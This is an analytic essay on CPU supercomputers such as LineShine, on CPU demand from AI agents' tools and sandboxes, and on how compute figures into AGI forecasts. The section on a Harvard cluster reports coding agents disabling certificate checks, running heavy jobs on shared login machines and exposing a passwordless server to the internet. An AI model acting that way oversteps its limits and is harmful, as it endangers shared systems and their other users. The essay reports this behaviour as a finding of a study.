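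CPUs suit such irregular work fairly well, but the work doesn't require a CPU-only machine. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The models differ too much to compare their speeds fairly.

The simulation provides very little evidence about intelligence, because the network never learned anything. Its synapse strengths stayed fixed, since biologists don't know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain to model those changes reliably. The researchers gave the network no task and instead compared spiking patterns in a normal brain and one with epilepsy, using a sample of 5,638 neurons. They acknowledge that detailed recordings to check such models are scarce, and that the simulated activity doesn't yet match brain scans well.

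The software saves memory by discarding the synapses and generating them again whenever a neuron fires. It can do this because it chose them at random, and reusing the same starting number for its random-number generator produces the same synapses. A language model's weights can't be regenerated this way because they hold what it learned in training. If CerebroSim's synapses could learn, the software would have to store each one. At 12 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would take up 1.2 million GB, slightly more than all the HBM on the processors that ran the simulation.

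## The work CPUs do around AI models

CPUs also do a growing amount of work in AI data centers that have plenty of GPUs. Much of this work comes from agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps and use other software to do it. The model runs on GPUs or TPUs, but most of the software it uses runs on CPUs.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug:

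1. A CPU server receives the request, turns the text into tokens and sends them to a GPU server.
2. The GPUs read the tokens and write a short reply, which contains a command to search the program's files for the faulty function.
3. The harness, an ordinary program that passes text between the model and its tools, runs the command on a CPU. It does this in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that keeps the agent away from everyone else's files.
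4. The harness sends the search results to the GPUs, which read them and write a change to the code.
5. CPUs compile the changed program and run its tests.
6. If a test fails, the error message goes to the GPUs and the cycle starts again.

Other agents use browsers or databases, which also run mostly on CPUs.

Developers use much the same arrangement to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the program usually scores the attempts by running tests. GPUs generate the attempts and calculate the new weights, while CPUs run the sandboxes and the tests.

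In a hypothetical example, a training step with 1,000 coding problems and 16 attempts at each needs 16,000 sandboxes. If each attempt takes five minutes on one core, 16,000 cores can finish them all in five minutes. 4,000 cores would take 20 minutes, and the GPUs might be idle for much of that time.

Some reinforcement learning needs less CPU work than this. Scoring an answer to a math problem may only take a comparison with the right answer. Simulated robots can often train entirely on GPUs, because thousands of copies go through the same physics calculations.

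### Why tools run on CPUs

Compilers and browsers rely on an operating system to open files, start other programs and connect to the network, and GPUs don't run operating systems. Compilers and browsers also branch constantly, which GPUs handle badly. Each agent's test suite can run on its own CPU core, and CPUs have circuits that help isolate virtual machines from one another.

The drawback is that a CPU has few cores to share among requests. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a coding agent on a system with a 72-core NVIDIA Grace CPU and an H200 GPU. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 64 to 128, the average tool call took 1.94 times as long because there were no longer enough cores, while the average model call took only 1.06 times as long.

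Letting fewer agents use the CPU at once sometimes helps. In a test of a web-search agent on the same system, with 13 new requests per second, Raj and colleagues got 1.7 times as much work done by allowing 64 requests at a time instead of 256. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on the task. An agent that answered questions by looking up documents finished 5.4 times as fast with one more core and a limit on simultaneous tool calls. The researchers expected such a limit to slow agents that fix bugs in real software, because the time spent waiting in line would outweigh the gain.

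### How much time and energy tools take

Raj and colleagues measured five kinds of agent on the Grace and H200 system and on a system that pairs a 64-core Intel Granite Rapids CPU with an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU. The table shows the share of total time that four of the agents spent on their main CPU tool.

| Agent | Main CPU tool | Intel CPU and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace CPU and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
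| Question answering | Searching 115 GB of documents | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Web search | Summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |

The fifth agent solved math problems with an online calculator. Running the model took 88 percent of its time on the first system and 77 percent on the second.

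These shares are probably higher than for the largest commercial agents. The tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model that reasons at length would spend more time on the GPU. The choice of tools also affects the shares. The document search used a slow method that compared each question with every stored document, and the web agent used a summarizer that runs on CPUs, though a language model could have done the job. Some of the researchers work at Intel, which sells server CPUs.

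The CPU's share of energy was usually lower than its share of time. On the Grace and H200 system, the CPU accounted for 61 percent of the energy used above idle level in document search. For the coding agent, its share was 10 to 16 percent with up to eight requests at once and 33 percent with 128. When idle, the Grace CPU drew 140 watts and the H200 drew 142.

### What a faster model gains

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a task when only part of it gets faster. If tools take a fraction f of the time and the model becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

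1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If tools take 40 percent of a task's time and the model becomes ten times as fast, the whole task becomes about 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06)). Even an infinitely fast model would make the task only 2.5 times as fast. After the tenfold improvement, tools take 87 percent of the remaining time, so faster CPUs or better tools would then help more than another GPU upgrade.

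The law helps explain the coding results in the table. If tools took equally long on both systems, the model would have to run three times as fast on the H200 for the tools' share to rise from 38 to 65 percent. The same calculation for the math agent gives a speedup of only 2.2 times. Slower tools on the Grace CPU may therefore explain part of the rise for the coding agent.

Amdahl's law applies to the time for a single task. A provider with many users can give the GPU other work while one agent waits for a tool. However, *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) describes CPUs and GPUs that are underused overall but nearly overloaded in short bursts. Waiting agents can also take up GPU memory, because their stored keys and values stay in HBM unless the server moves them to the CPU's memory and back, or discards them and computes them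 again later.

With enough users, a faster GPU needs more CPU cores beside it. Suppose each agent's cycle takes 6 seconds on the model and 4 seconds on a tool that occupies one core, and that a GPU serves 100 agents at once. At any moment, another 67 agents are using tools and occupying 67 cores. A new GPU that runs the model ten times as fast, while still serving 100 agents at once, completes ten times as many cycles per second and needs 667 cores to stay busy. Tools that mostly wait for a website or a disk need fewer cores, because several can share one.

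### CPU-to-GPU ratios and demand

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server, from 2022, has two 56-core CPUs and eight GPUs, or 14 cores per GPU. The Vera Rubin rack has 44 cores per GPU, about three times as many. But a Rubin GPU has four times the H100's BF16 speed and almost six times its memory bandwidth, so the number of cores per GPU has grown more slowly than GPU speed. Vera's faster cores partly make up for the difference.

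These ratios leave out separate CPU servers, where a provider can run as many sandboxes as it needs. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the balance between CPUs and GPUs as more important than ever for the largest cloud companies.

Intel's results support the claim that CPU demand has surged. Its data center revenue growth set a 15-year record in the third quarter of 2026, but Intel still couldn't meet demand (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). Martin says one big driver is AI agents, which lead data center operators to install more CPUs.

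AMD is benefiting too. In *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, Morgan (2026) describes agents as a major opportunity for AMD, even though it might not be taking any of NVIDIA's share of the AI systems market. In *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*, Constantin (2026) reports that Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, also argues that agents rely more heavily on CPUs.

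Papermaster's company sells CPUs, so Intel's revenue and shortages are better evidence than his argument. But they don't show how much of the growth comes from agents, because companies are building data centers of all kinds and a shortage can raise revenue by raising prices.

### Could a CPU supercomputer run the tools?

LineShine has 13.8 million CPU cores, as many as a Vera Rubin installation with 313,000 GPUs. If each sandbox needed 4 GB of memory, the machine could hold about 3.3 million of them, far more than the 16,000 in the training example. A CPU-only supercomputer could therefore, in principle, do a lot of this work.

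Running sandboxes would waste most of LineShine's special features, though. Sandboxes don't need to exchange data with one another, and a command and its output often take up only a few kilobytes, so an ordinary network is fast enough. The sandboxes don't have to be near the GPUs either, because a network delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters when a test run takes minutes. The compilers and browsers that run in them also make little use of FP64 matrix units.

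LineShine's processors also have too little memory for this job. Each core has less than 1 GB on average, compared with 4 GB for a 192-core AMD EPYC with 768 GB. If each sandbox used 4 GB, LineShine would run out of memory with three quarters of its cores unused. It has as many cores as about 72,000 of those EPYCs but only as much memory as about 17,000. Its cores also run at 1.55 GHz, which slows down tests that can't be split among several cores. Programs compiled for Intel and AMD chips would need Arm versions or emulation to run on LineShine.

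Users of scientific machines normally state how many processors they need and for how long, then wait in a queue. A simulation that will run for a day can wait a few hours, but an agent may need the result of a ten-second test before it can continue. A cloud company can start sandboxes immediately on ordinary servers and add more servers as demand grows.

### When agents arrived at supercomputing centers

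AI agents already use scientific computing clusters, mostly because researchers run them there. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Harvard cluster with 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs for almost four weeks in July 2026. The 19.5 percent of users who ran coding agents submitted 55.8 percent of jobs and used 29.1 percent of CPU core-hours and 42.7 percent of GPU-hours.

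The agents were commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose models normally run in other data centers, so the GPU-hours went mainly to the researchers' own jobs. Agents may not have caused all of this use, because researchers with a lot of computing to do may be quicker to adopt agents.

| On the Harvard cluster | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
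| Jobs that finish within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs canceled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Time before submitting a revised job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Unchanged memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

The last row shows that agents learned from failures better than people did, at least within a session, but often did not retain what they learned afterwards. Among agent users who had failures, 57 percent had the same one on at least two separate occasions.

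These small jobs and queries loaded the scheduler, and the way agents read files strained the file system, which works best when programs read large files from start to finish. Agents made 28 times as many calls to file-reading and editing tools per submitted job as humans did. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which forces it to read long files in slices. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, attributes it to training instead. He says developers trained these models on records of people working on laptops, and then by reinforcement learning in virtual machines with no shared resources, so the models never learned to account for other users on a shared system. If he is right, larger context windows alone won't solve the problem.

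Some of the agents' behavior was a security risk. Zheng and colleagues saw agents turn off certificate checks, run heavy computations on the shared computers meant for logging in, and start a server that exposed the cluster to the internet without a password.

Lockwood reports from the SC26 supercomputing conference that many centers were unprepared for agents. Some of the most sophisticated centers were the least prepared, while some midsize ones, whose users tend to be less experienced, had the most experience with agents. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) describes the way agents use Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with more than 5,000 NVIDIA GH200s, as unprecedented. The University of Wisconsin's CHTC lets agents help prepare and troubleshoot jobs on its shared login computers but tells users not to let agents run the scientific work there.

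Agents can also work with the queues. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system that submits jobs to several supercomputers and leaves the agent inactive until there is a result or a decision to make. The supercomputer is then one of the agent's tools, and a large physics simulation can make full use of its FP64 arithmetic and fast network, which a coding sandbox would leave idle.

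## Supercomputers in forecasts of AGI

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs, then when computers will provide it at a price somebody will pay. The predicted dates depend heavily on which computers forecasters count, and several forecasters excluded supercomputers long before LineShine existed.

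### From the retina to the H100

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) says the retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that before 2030.

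The biggest supercomputers of 1998, which combined thousands of ordinary microprocessors, could already do a few million MIPS. Moravec based his forecast date on the computing power $1,000 would buy rather than on these machines, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one human when scientists needed it for simulations. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers couldn't afford anything faster.

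Moravec also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he started with 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, moved to 10¹³ in the 1980s, and reached 10¹⁴ when he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. By 2004 several CPU-only supercomputers had passed his 1980s estimate, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. However, these machines weren't available for robotics.

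The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in The Singularity Is Near (2005), using an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. He also tracked how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

Some researchers thought communication might matter more than arithmetic. The research group AI Impacts compared brains with computers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a benchmark in which a computer follows the connections in a huge network. This mostly tests how fast the machine can find scattered data and pass small messages between processors. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021) gives the group's estimate for the brain as 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer reached 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS in 2014 (IBM's Sequoia) and 1.0 × 10¹⁴ in 2021 (Fugaku). Both machines used only CPUs, so this is the measure on which CPU supercomputers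 look most relevant.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the problem is overstated by about a factor of 1,000. Most connections in the brain are short, so if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 mm across, most signals would stay on one chip. Only about 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ per second would travel between chips.

Two reports from 2020 connected these estimates to modern AI. Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach the brain's synapses each second and that imitating each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP. His central estimate for the whole brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ajeya Cotra then used several "biological anchors" to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied Carlsmith's figure by 30 years, or about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied that by about 1,000 because she expected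 computers to learn less efficiently than brains. She gave this anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

Byrnes reports that Cotra put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2019 at about $10 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That is the price of low-precision arithmetic on a GPU. A V100 GPU that rents for a dollar an hour and runs at a quarter of its 16-bit peak would do 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At 64-bit precision (FP64), it would do less than a third of that, even at full speed.

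By then, other forecasters had also moved away from general-purpose processors. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) noted that GPU and CPU trends had diverged and concluded that forecasts should follow increasingly specialized chips. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, measured the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents and projected that it would grow tenfold by the end of 2027. The group's December 2025 AI Futures Model treats compute for experiments as an input that speeds up AI research, alongside human and automated labor.

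| Forecast | Quantity | Hardware counted | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions/s | General-purpose computers costing $1,000 | None, counts instructions |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ calculations/s | Computers costing $1,000 | Not fixed |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Supercomputers | None, counts connections followed |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Any computer | Not fixed |
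| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ FLOP, then about 1,000 times more | Chips at deep-learning prices | In effect 16-bit |
| AI 2027 | H100-equivalents | AI chips | Depends on the conversion to H100s |

### The argument that CPU supercomputers are irrelevant

A commenter on Byrnes' post argued that "CPU based supercomputers are completely irrelevant for AGI considerations." Byrnes had calculated that simulating a brain would take 200 kilowatts, using an efficiency of 5 billion FLOP per joule from a list of supercomputers. The commenter replied that one A100 GPU does more than 10¹⁵ operations per second on 250 watts, which is about 800 times as efficient, and that GPUs beat CPUs at memory bandwidth, at arithmetic on scattered data and above all at matrix multiplication. Byrnes agreed that the GPU figure was closer to what one should expect.

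Much of that gap comes from the number format. An A100 does at most 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP64, or 78 billion FLOP per joule at 250 watts. That is 16 times Byrnes' figure, and the remaining factor of about 50 comes from using much shorter number formats than FP64.

The comment jumps from a comparison of chips to a conclusion about AGI. The full argument needs a few more steps:

1. So far as hardware limits progress towards AGI, the limit is the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI models.
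2. CPU-only machines supply little of it per dollar and per watt.
3. Few such machines exist, compared with the clusters of AI companies.
4. Counting them therefore changes the estimate of available compute only slightly, which barely moves the forecast date.

People have disputed the first step since Moravec's time. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that many AI researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, not speed. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he still thought computing power set the pace of progress. If those researchers were right, though, CPU supercomputers would matter even less, because extra hardware of any kind wouldn't bring AGI much closer.

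The evidence on energy supports the second step well. At peak BF16 speed, an H100 does four times as much work per watt as LineShine's LX2, and a Rubin GPU does about six times as much. Cost is harder to compare because nobody sells the LX2. An ordinary server CPU with matrix units, such as Granite Rapids, would have to cost about a twentieth as much as an H100 to match it per dollar in large-batch work, and high-end server CPUs cost far more than that.

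For the third step, one can add up the largest machines. LineShine's peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 11,000 H100s, OceanLight's about 5,800 and Fugaku's about 2,200. Together they equal about 19,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. This total overstates the CPU computing power available to any one developer, since OceanLight's processors are partly accelerators and no single developer could use machines in both China and Japan.

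### How far an error moves the date

Suppose AGI needs an amount of compute R, developers now have C, and C grows by a factor of g each year. They reach R after t years, where

C × gᵗ = R, so t = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln g

If developers really have k times as much compute as the forecaster thought, the date comes earlier by

ln k ÷ ln g years

Moravec used the same reasoning in his reply to Hanson. He estimated that if 1 percent of AI researchers had all the researchers' computers, each would have 100 times the power, "about a seven year advantage." With computing power doubling every year, the formula gives 6.6 years.

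The table shows the shift for three growth rates. The slowest, a tenfold fall in the price of computing every 12 years, is the lower end of the range in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*. Fourfold growth is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the compute in the largest training runs.

| Error in available compute | Tenfold every 12 years | Doubling every year | Fourfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 months | 7 weeks | 25 days |
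| 2 times | 3.6 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 5 times | 8.4 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 12 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 36 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Adding all three CPU machines to a forecast that counted only Colossus would increase the total by 9.5 percent and, if compute grows fourfold a year, bring the forecast date of AGI forward by 24 days. If the forecast started instead from a cluster five times as large, about the size of today's leader on Epoch's trend, the date would move forward by five days.

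Other uncertainties matter far more. Multiplying Carlsmith's ranges for signals and FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold spread that corresponds to 6.6 years of growth at the same rate.

The formula assumes that all the compute is useful and that growth is steady. If shortages of memory or electricity slowed growth, any given error would shift the forecast by more time. Faster progress in algorithms would have the opposite effect. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes an OpenAI finding that better algorithms brought a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or about 1.7-fold per year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, a tenfold error would shift the forecast by 1.2 years instead of 1.7.

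### Why the TOP500 is a worse problem for forecasters

Forecasters can safely leave out CPU supercomputers, but they can still go badly wrong if they use the TOP500 list to measure progress in AI hardware. Judging LineShine's BF16 speed by its HPL score overstates that speed about fivefold, which shifts the forecast AGI date by 1.2 years if growth is fourfold a year.

Extrapolating the TOP500 list is worse, because it also gets the growth rate, g, wrong. LineShine's HPL score is about five times that of Fugaku, which led the list in 2020, so the record has grown by about 31 percent a year. Epoch found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold a year. If AGI needed 100 times today's compute, the TOP500 trend would put it 17 years away and the cluster trend would put it five years away. Extrapolating the list would be a mistake even if every machine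 on it used GPUs, because HPL measures FP64 performance and most AI clusters never enter the list.

By Moravec's account, AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS for three decades. Supercomputer records would have misled forecasters in the same way during that time.

### Routes to AGI that might suit CPUs

Developers could conceivably reach AGI by simulating a brain instead of training a language model. Like the CerebroSim run on LineShine, this would involve scattered memory access and huge numbers of small messages, so a GPU's advertised speed would be a poor guide to its performance. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough to run a human-level AGI, and gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 GPU would be enough. A respondent objects that the GPU reaches such speeds only in dense matrix multiplication,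 while the brain's operations are highly sparse.

Byrnes makes a good general argument against the simulation route, which is that copying an algorithm takes far less computation than simulating the hardware that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990 that ran at about 3 MHz. A nearly perfect imitation needed a 3 GHz PC, but one good enough to play games ran on 25 MHz PCs. Anyone who understood the brain well enough to get intelligence out of a simulation would probably understand enough to write a more efficient program.

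Even if memory bandwidth were all that mattered, LineShine would equal only about 54,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of Colossus in 2025. Adding it to Colossus would bring the forecast date forward by two months if compute grows fourfold a year.

The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by all the nervous systems that led to humans. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* questions whether this estimate can serve as an upper bound, because simulating the environment those animals lived in might also take a lot of computation. Cotra thought the model's own computation would probably make up most of the total, but wasn't sure. CPU supercomputers are good at many physical simulations, but GPUs can do a lot of them too. An environment that took a lot of computation to simulate would therefore make the forecast date for AGI later without making CPU-only machines essential.

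A brain-like learning algorithm could also make LineShine look powerful. In his 2021 post, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered algorithm very different from today's neural networks. On that assumption, he thinks Cotra's thousandfold penalty is wrong and 10²⁴ FLOP or less could be enough for training. At 30 percent utilisation, LineShine could do that much BF16 arithmetic in three and a half days, whereas training with Cotra's penalty would take it almost ten years. But a thousand H100s, which many companies have, could also do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The date of AGI would therefore depend on when someone discovers the algorithm, and another supercomputer would hardly affect it.

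The objection about algorithms is harder to dismiss. Researchers chose designs partly because GPUs run them well, so they may have missed better methods that GPUs run badly. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) warn in *All in on MatMul?* that relying entirely on matrix multiplication risks an "innovation monoculture." If a better method needed irregular memory access or constant branching, a count of today's AI chips would overstate the useful compute, and CPUs would make up a larger share of it.

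Someone would still have to find that method, and researchers can test new ideas on ordinary CPU servers without a national supercomputer. Scaling the method up would then take time. Byrnes counts seven years from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, to GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that a new brain-like algorithm would need three to six years, because much of the existing equipment and expertise would carry over. Chip designers could use those years to build accelerators for the new method. A CPU supercomputer might have an early advantage, but this would change the date of AGI only if the method reached AGI before those chips arrived.

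Specialized machines disappointed in the 1990s, which is a reason for some humility here. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec describes trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 for the workstation on his desk. Another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, agreed that specialized hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, but he doubted that this would always be true, and GPUs later proved him right.

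### When one kind of chip is scarce

Export controls leave China with fewer GPUs, so LineShine makes up a larger share of its computing power. If a country had the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, LineShine would add 22 percent to its computing power and let it train a given model about seven weeks sooner, assuming fourfold annual growth.

A country that can make the LX2 can also make accelerators. China's CNIS supercomputer, which uses GPU-like chips, has about twice LineShine's peak 16-bit performance. It would take 18 LineShines to match Colossus as it was in March 2025, and together they would need more than 800,000 processors and about 760 megawatts of power. A government that wanted AGI would do better to use its chip factories for accelerators. A forecast of when anyone will first build AGI depends mainly on the developers with the most compute, so China's CPU machines would matter more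 to a forecast of how far China is behind.

A law or treaty that limited GPUs but not CPUs would change the argument much more, because it would remove most of the compute that CPU machines are small in comparison to. If algorithms kept improving 44-fold every seven years, they would make up for the GPU's 20-fold lead in large-batch work in about five and a half years. It would probably take longer, because researchers would also be running their experiments on slower machines. Such a limit would therefore delay AGI rather than prevent it, and CPU supercomputers would become some of the most important machines to watch.

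Governments can avoid this loophole by regulating performance instead of product names. Under the American export rule of October 2023, a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and the main threshold is 4,800. The LX2 is a CPU, but it scores 7,680 in INT8, which exceeds the threshold.

Byrnes' estimate for running an AGI is more worrying for anyone hoping to control AGI through hardware. He thinks the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which would fit in an LX2's 32 GB of fast memory. The LX2 also does more than twice his estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in BF16. If he is right, LineShine could run tens of thousands of human-level AGIs once somebody had trained one, although the objection about sparse operations also applies here. CPU supercomputers could then affect how widely AGI spread,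 even if they didn't affect when it arrived.

A shortage of CPUs to run agents' tools and tests might also hold back AI progress. If it left half of a developer's GPUs idle, usable compute would halve. With compute growing fourfold a year, the forecast date of AGI would then slip by six months, far more than LineShine could make up. This is a good reason to include server CPUs in a forecast, but not CPU supercomputers, which are poorly suited to that work.

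### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers of any kind

In May 2026, Lockwood argued more broadly in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that developers no longer need enormous clusters, whatever chips they contain, to make better models. He helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft and now works for VAST, so he has both inside knowledge of AI infrastructure and a commercial interest in it.

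Lockwood's main evidence is what happened after GPT-4. Microsoft built a much larger supercomputer to train its successor, and in February 2025 OpenAI released a huge model, evidently GPT-4.5. OpenAI deprecated it two months later and shut it down in July. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. Lockwood assumes that GPT-4o ran on one server with eight H100s and that the two models had similar profit margins, which implies that the larger model ran on about 120 GPUs. OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed users far more, and he infers that it was trained on an older, smaller supercomputer.

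He adds that huge training runs are miserable to operate. Their GPUs are often among the first off the production line, many of the errors are new, and a run can fail after weeks. According to Lockwood, data from a couple of dozen production runs suggest that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days. He thinks companies still build giant clusters mostly because they committed to them years ago. Microsoft, for example, bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out.

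The GPT-4.5 story is good evidence that a bigger model isn't always a better product, but weaker evidence for Lockwood's claim that scaling laws failed. Those laws mostly predict how well a model predicts text, and its predictions can improve even if customers don't think the improvement is worth 15 times the price. His figure of 120 GPUs also depends on the profit margins being equal, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. He doesn't say which companies the production runs came from.

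The evidence from later models is mixed. Lockwood's example of a medium-sized job is 10,000 GPUs running for a month. With H100s at 40 percent utilisation, that is 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026 with 40 billion active parameters, probably fits his account. If its developers used 30 trillion training tokens, the main training run would have taken 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three weeks on that cluster.

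Grok 4 doesn't fit Lockwood's account. It is a reasoning model that came out in July 2025, after the change of direction that Lockwood describes, and Epoch estimates that its training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would have taken the 10,000 GPUs four years, compared with about ten weeks for 200,000. Models have kept improving quickly since Lockwood wrote, but leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so this progress doesn't show whether giant clusters were necessary.

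Microsoft's plans are evidence against the idea that giant clusters stay in use only because of sunk costs. Lockwood quotes the company as intending to spread training runs over several Fairwater sites in different regions, which would make little sense if one site were already larger than any run needed. He also accepts that a large cluster usefully speeds up training. With 100,000 GPUs instead of 10,000, a month of training takes three days, so developers find out sooner whether a design works.

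Lockwood's argument is about the size of one machine, and most forecasts depend on total compute. A company with 200,000 GPUs can train one huge model or run 20 experiments on 10,000 GPUs each, and the experiments may bring AGI sooner. If he is right, forecasters should pay less attention to the largest cluster and more to developers' total compute.

His view also makes LineShine look more promising, because its peak BF16 performance equals that of 11,000 H100s, about the size of his medium cluster. A team with the whole machine to itself might train a competitive model if it could raise utilisation well above the 15.7 percent of the satellite-image run. But GPU clusters of that size are common, so one more machine of that size would still do little to change the forecast date of AGI.
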